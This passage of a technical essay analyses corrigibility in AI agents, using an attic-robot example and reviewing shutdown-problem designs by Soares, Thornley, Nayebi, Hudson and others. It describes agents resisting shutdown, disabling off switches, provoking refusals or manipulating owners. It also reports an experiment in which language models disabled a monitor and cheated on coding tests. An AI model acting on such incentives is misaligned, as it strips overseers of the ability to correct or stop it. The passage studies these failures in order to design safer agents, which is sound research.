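Raising this precision increases both the practical and the epistemic value of waiting when results are hidden. At 90% confidence and λ = 1, the incentive to wait rises from −0.29 if the robot thinks she is right 60% of the time to −0.03 at 80% and +0.15 at 90%. Raising this precision is therefore a better way to encourage deference than adjusting λ, which increases one kind of value at the expense of the other.

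But a robot that gives her decisions more weight also learns faster from them. Suppose it starts out 50% confident that she wants old newspapers thrown out, and asks her about one bundle after another. After one approval, its confidence equals her assumed reliability, so only curiosity keeps it asking. After a second, it stops. It stops after two approvals whether the designer sets her reliability at 60%, 80% or 99%, because a higher setting raises the confidence the robot needs before it stops but also makes each approval count for more.

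The precision setting can also differ from the source's actual reliability. In Heins's first run, the hints were always right, but the agent's model set their accuracy at only 70%. The agent therefore needed two hints, when one would have been enough at a setting of 100%.

An agent can avoid a badly chosen setting by inferring the precision from experience. But, as with the overconfident priors in the previous section, a confident agent that does this dismisses part of each objection as noise, which also affects its willingness to wait. Suppose the robot is again 99% confident that the box should go and starts with the same tally of eight right decisions and two wrong ones. She calls up from downstairs to object repeatedly. The table compares this robot with one that holds her reliability fixed at 80%. The gain from waiting is the expected payoff of waiting minus that of the best alternative,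 excluding epistemic value.

| Objections | Confidence, $r$ fixed | Gain from waiting, $r$ fixed | Confidence, $r$ inferred | Estimate of $r$ | Gain from waiting, $r$ inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | −0.19 | 99% | 80% | −0.19 |
| 1 | 96% | −0.16 | 96% | 73% | −0.23 |
| 2 | 86% | −0.06 | 89% | 68% | −0.21 |
| 3 | 61% | 0.19 | 77% | 67% | −0.10 |
| 4 | 28% | 0.08 | 60% | 69% | 0.09 |

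When the robot infers how reliable the human is, her first objection makes it less willing to wait for her. Its confidence falls by three percentage points, but its estimate of her reliability falls by seven because it treats her objection as probably a mistake. Until her third objection, it is less willing to wait than if she had said nothing, and she has to object four times before it gains from waiting. When her reliability is fixed, each of the first three objections makes the robot more willing to wait.

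Inferring precision therefore works best while the robot is still unsure, when it can attribute its owner's objections to her wishes rather than to poor judgment. A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the precision, but then the robot can't notice if she approves everything without looking. The robot could instead estimate her reliability only from decisions whose right answer it later learns, such as boxes she asks to have back. Her objection to throwing out the current box would then count fully, because it wouldn't first lower the robot's estimate of her reliability. This keeps a mistaken robot correctable for longer, but if the robot had no doubt left, her objection still wouldn't change its belief.

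## What could keep the agent deferring once it is certain?

No precision setting gives an agent that is certain a reason to defer, so a designer can either stop the agent from staying certain or give it a reason to defer that does not depend on doubt. As before, the attic figures are calculations, not published findings.

### Preferences that change

People change their minds, and a designer can include this in the agent's transition model. Suppose the attic robot is certain that its owner wants old papers thrown out, but its model gives her a 2% chance of changing her mind in each round. After $k$ rounds without evidence, its confidence is

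$$\tfrac12\left(1 + 0.96^k\right),$$

or 98% after one round, 96.1% after two and 94.2% after three. Suppose also that she is right 95% of the time and that the robot has no curiosity and never sees the results of its actions. It then acts alone for two rounds and asks in the third. Her approval raises its confidence to 99.7%, which again takes three rounds to fall below 95%, so deference becomes periodic.

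If the chance of a change is $f$ per round, a robot that starts out certain asks once the number of rounds, $k$, exceeds $\ln(2r-1)/\ln(1-2f)$. The table gives the number of rounds before it asks.

| Chance of a change per round | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 0.9$ | $r = 0.95$ | $r = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 256 | 112 | 53 | 11 |

Between questions, the robot acts without giving her a chance to stop it, so a single irreversible mistake in those rounds would defeat the safeguard.

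Curiosity can remove these gaps. With λ = 1 and hidden results, the robot waits for this owner until its confidence reaches about 98.6%. Its confidence is never that high at the start of a round, so it asks every time. If it can instead see her reaction after each action, it learns what she currently wants, so it starts the next round 98% confident, acts again, and never asks.

When preferences really do change, the robot's doubt is justified and doesn't lower the owner's payoff. If they don't change, each question to this owner lowers her payoff by 0.05 on average, because she sometimes refuses by mistake. That loss is much smaller than the loss from holding the robot permanently at even odds with a less reliable owner. But wrongly assuming that her preferences might change also protects her against a robot that is certain and wrong. After one round of possible change, the robot's confidence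 is only 98%, so her objections can lower it again, and two in successive rounds bring it to about 12%. This protection covers only changes that the model allows, so it doesn't help if the model leaves out what she wants.

A capable learner may also discover that the assumption is false. Suppose it learns from experience how often the owner's wishes change, starting as if it had seen one change in 50 rounds. After 450 more rounds without a change, it estimates the chance of a change at 0.2% per round, and once certain of what the owner wants, it goes 27 rounds before asking. Fixing the rate at 2% prevents this, but an agent that compares model structures may then drop the assumption. After 500 rounds in which the owner plainly wants the same thing, a model without changes fits the evidence about 24,000 times better than one with the 2% rate.

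Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, preserve a different kind of doubt, about how low rewards can go. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and a lot to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. With $L = 99$, an agent that otherwise expects a reward of 1 hands over control if it sees a 2% chance of permanent disaster.

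Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that it does not cause simple kinds of new event until a mentor has. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, and the agent is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly. It consults its mentors less and less often, so its caution covers unfamiliar situations. The attic robot's problem is that it is certain about a familiar situation.

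### A habit of waiting

Because the habit term $E$ does not depend on expected free energy, a habit of waiting survives certainty, but it has a fixed size. Let a correct action be worth $S$ and a wrong one $-S$. For a robot that is certain the action is good, the odds of waiting rather than acting are

$$\frac{E_{\text{wait}}}{E_{\text{act}}}\; e^{-\gamma\lambda S(1-r)}.$$

The table shows how often the robot waits when it chooses between waiting and acting, with γ = λ = 1 and an owner who is right 90% of the time.

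| Stakes $S$ | Habit favours waiting 10 to 1 | Habit favours waiting 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 79% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 6% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 4% |

With a tenfold habit, the robot stops favouring waiting once the stakes pass 23, and with a thousandfold habit, once they pass 69. For the robot to keep favouring waiting, the habit would have to grow exponentially with the stakes. The habit therefore protects the owner only when little depends on her decision. It also makes the robot wait for anyone who holds the switch, including a toddler.

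The agent's habits can erode too if it learns them by counting its past choices. Suppose the tenfold habit consists of ten counts for waiting and one for acting. If the robot then bypassed its owner on nine high-stakes boxes, it would bring the counts level at ten each and cancel the habit.

Giving the plan of acting a habit weight of zero makes waiting unconditional, like the hard-coded shutdown in Carey's example. It has the same weakness, because it blocks only the plans the designer thought to list.

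### Preferring to obey

A designer can instead make obedience one of the agent's preferred outcomes. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will not be indifferent between complying with a shutdown request and ignoring it. This preference could remain after the agent has learned everything else about those wishes.

It is difficult to decide how much value the robot should place on obeying a refusal. Suppose the robot is certain that throwing out a box is worth 1, and its owner mistakenly refuses one time in ten. If obeying a refusal is worth $c$, waiting for the owner's answer is worth $0.9 + 0.1c$. The robot therefore prefers waiting to acting only if $c$ is above 1, in which case it also prefers being refused to throwing out the box.

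Tampering usually takes some effort, so a designer has a small range of values for $c$ that prevent it. If disabling the switch takes effort equivalent to 0.02, the robot leaves it alone as long as $c$ is at least 0.8. If the same effort would let the robot describe the box so badly that she refuses half the time, it does so once $c$ passes 1.05. Values from 0.8 to 1.05 therefore prevent both kinds of tampering. If the effort is only 0.002, the range shrinks to between 0.98 and 1.005.

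*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the term to AI safety, proves the general result for a model in which an agent acts, its programmers may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. The agent will give up some utility to prevent the press if shutting down yields too little utility (Theorem 1), and to cause the press if shutting down yields too much (Theorem 2). In the second case, an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

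No constant payoff $c$ is always safe, because the safe range changes with the value of the agent's work. With $c = 1$ and tampering at 0.02, the robot disables the switch when a box is worth 2 and provokes a refusal when a box is worth 0.5. In an active inference agent, $c$ must also make up for the learning that permanent shutdown would prevent. At λ = 1, each later yes-or-no question at even odds raises the required $c$ by 0.69.

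Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong that recalculates the payoff for each action. When someone presses the button, the agent receives compensation for everything it expected to achieve without the press. They prove that this agent shuts down when told to and will not pay anything to change the chance of a press. However, it behaves beforehand as if nobody will ever press the button, which has two bad effects:

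- The agent has no reason to keep the shutdown system working. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't spend any effort on making the machines stop when someone presses the button.
- It can benefit from having the button pressed after bad news. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 for heads and nothing for tails, or 5 on average. The agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, which raises its expected score to 10 because the compensation assumes that the coin landed heads.

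*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) accepts the second theorem's incentive and makes shutdown the agent's goal. An agent that escapes human control would then switch itself off instead of harming anyone. The paper argues that the danger of such an agent manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. Even if that is right, the goal makes the agent stop, but deference also requires it to continue when the human approves.

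### Ranking obedience first

The remaining designs come from outside active inference. Nayebi gives an agent five objectives in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on any of the others.

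For example, suppose the task can gain or lose at most 10 points, and the smallest possible penalty for an irreversible effect is half a point. Weights of 74, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. With these weights, the best policy in a single round is to wait whenever possible, even for an agent that is certain. But if the owner is right only 60% of the time, a robot that is certain and correct loses 0.4 per box by waiting for her. Nayebi also proves that the human benefits on average, but only if she stops actions that she expects to do harm and shutdown is harmless on average.

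This guarantee requires a limit on what the task can be worth, which a fixed habit lacks. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. The extended theorem requires a safety margin that is no greater than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, but greater than a quantity that adds up all the weights and grows with the agent's concern for the future. Both conditions can hold only if the agent values a payoff one round away at less than a ninth of an immediate one, so the theorem does not cover agents that plan far ahead.

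Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar ranking by a different argument. They give a robot a bonus for following the human's instruction, whether to shut down or to continue, so it gains nothing by shutting itself down when told to continue. But enough tasks can outweigh a fixed bonus. If the bonus is 10 and disobeying lets the robot finish 11 tasks worth 1 each, it disobeys. An infinite bonus makes the robot useless because it can no longer tell a good task from a bad one, since infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2.

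The paper's solution is a lexicographic preference, under which the robot compares options by obedience first, and by task value only if they are equally obedient. It recommends building this preference in, because a robot that learns from examples without being told which instruction applied will learn to prefer whichever outcome was more common. It also covers humans who cannot compare some options, but that inability is not what makes the robot shut down.

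Their proof assumes that the shutdown instruction is clear and its effects are predictable. In practice, one plan will nearly always have a slightly higher chance of obedience than another, and an agent that strictly ranks obedience above its task will choose that plan however badly it does the task. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown system above all else might use its resources to check that system repeatedly.

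### No preference about how long it runs

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes an agent that has preferences only between possible lives of the same length. It may prefer a short life with more paperclips to an equally short one with fewer, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one, however many paperclips each contains. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never makes a sacrifice to change how long it is likely to run.

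In Thornley's example, an agent that wants only paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it.

| | Chance of a long life | Paperclips if life is short | Paperclips if life is long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 90% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown. It finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in each case, so it allows it. This reasoning does not depend on the agent being uncertain or having the right goal.

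The argument assumes that resisting uses up resources the agent could have spent on its goal. But an agent might block the switch by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of it. It might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If resisting and surviving would raise the number of paperclips it expects to make to 10, the comparison by length no longer favours allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so such an agent would put almost no effort into resisting.

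Thorstad objects that this indifference can make an agent less useful. In one small game, an agent can collect more coins if it first presses a button that makes the game longer. An ordinary agent learns to press it, while an agent trained to have no preference about length presses it only some of the time, however many coins the longer game would offer. By the same logic, a household robot would make no effort to charge its battery if running flat counts as shutdown. The training does seem to work in simple settings. Thorstad reports that agents in small grid worlds learned to vary the length of their lives while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extend the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

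However, an agent can allow shutdown without deferring. Suppose a refusal would switch the attic robot off for good. If the robot's life turns out to be short, acting immediately gets the box thrown out and waiting does not. If its life is long, the two plans do equally well. Thornley's agent therefore throws out the box without asking, although it makes no effort to disable the switch. If a refusal only blocks a single action and doesn't end the robot's life, its indifference to how long it lives gives it no reason to respect the refusal either.

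### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) changes how an agent with almost any goal scores its actions. The agent is first given the ability to refuse corrections without penalty, so it has no reason to work to prevent them. Each action then receives the score the agent would expect under its original goal if it refused all corrections, whether or not it actually refuses them. A small bonus makes accepting corrections score higher than refusing them. The agent also considers only the score of its present action, so it gains nothing by protecting its future goals.

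Suppose a robot can either go straight to its target, though someone may shut it down on the way, or first take a detour to disable the shutdown signal. The illustrative scores below include a bonus of 0.1.

| Action | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Disable the signal, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
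| Disable the signal, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now goes straight and accepts shutdown. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept a correction, whether or not one arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. This avoids the problem in Soares and colleagues' second theorem.

Hudson proves that the new goal makes the agent accept corrections without reducing its performance before the first one. The proof requires that the original goal place no value on its own survival, and that people and the environment respond to the agent's actions and not to its hidden goal. Corrections must also arrive through channels the designer has chosen, and blocking these channels must take at least a little effort. A further version covers agents that create other agents, but it requires a list of the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

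Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time under the original goal and 1% under the transformed one. They still cheated in 92% of cases, because the method makes an agent accept correction but does not improve its goal. The test shows that models can follow such a goal when instructed to, but not that training would instil it.

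Since the robot scores its actions as if it could ignore refusals, it also has no reason to ask before it acts. Hudson proves that the robot lets people interrupt an action partway through, but they have to notice in time. Nayebi's design comes closest to deference among those that do not rely on uncertainty, because it rewards the robot directly for waiting.

### Can one expected free energy score express these designs?

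A designer can carry over much of Nayebi's weighted sum by adding the weighted objectives together and using the result as the log preference. The weights must then also be large enough to outweigh epistemic value, which can reach 13.8 nats in a model with a million hidden states. The penalty for irreversible effects would need a separate term, because it compares the agent's predictions with those the agent would have made had it done nothing, while pragmatic value only averages preferences over outcomes.

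A strict ranking that puts obedience first generally cannot be expressed as a single score. Giving disobedience a preferred probability of zero makes its log preference minus infinity, so any plan with the slightest chance of disobedience scores infinitely badly. An agent that can never rule out disobeying by missing a signal would then rate all its plans the same, which is the problem Benavoli and colleagues found with an infinite bonus. To keep the strict ranking, the agent would have to compare plans by obedience first and use expected free energy only to break ties.

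Thornley's agent has no preference between many pairs of lives, and giving each life a single number can't represent this. If the agent has no preference between a short life and either of two long ones, all three would need the same number, even if it prefers one long life to the other. For choices between uncertain prospects, however, Thornley derives a rule that gives each prospect a single score. The agent adds up the value it expects for each possible length of life, ignoring how likely each length is. An active inference agent could do the same by scoring each length separately and weighting them equally. If it also calculated epistemic value this way, the learning it would lose by being switched off would no longer count against shutdown. But it would be ignoring its own predictions of how long it will run, which ordinary expected free energy does not allow.

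Utility indifference and Hudson's transformation also need more than a fixed preference distribution. Utility indifference uses compensation that changes with every plan. Under Hudson's transformation, the agent scores each action by what would happen if it refused corrections, even though it expects to accept them. A designer could calculate expected free energy as if the agent would refuse corrections, then add the bonus for accepting them.

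Hudson's bonus can be arbitrarily small if the agent always picks the best action, but many active inference agents sample their plans. With γ = 1 and a bonus of 0.1, such an agent would accept corrections only 52% of the time. Accepting 99% of them would require a bonus of about 4.6/γ. A larger bonus does no harm here, because the agent receives it whether or not a correction arrives.
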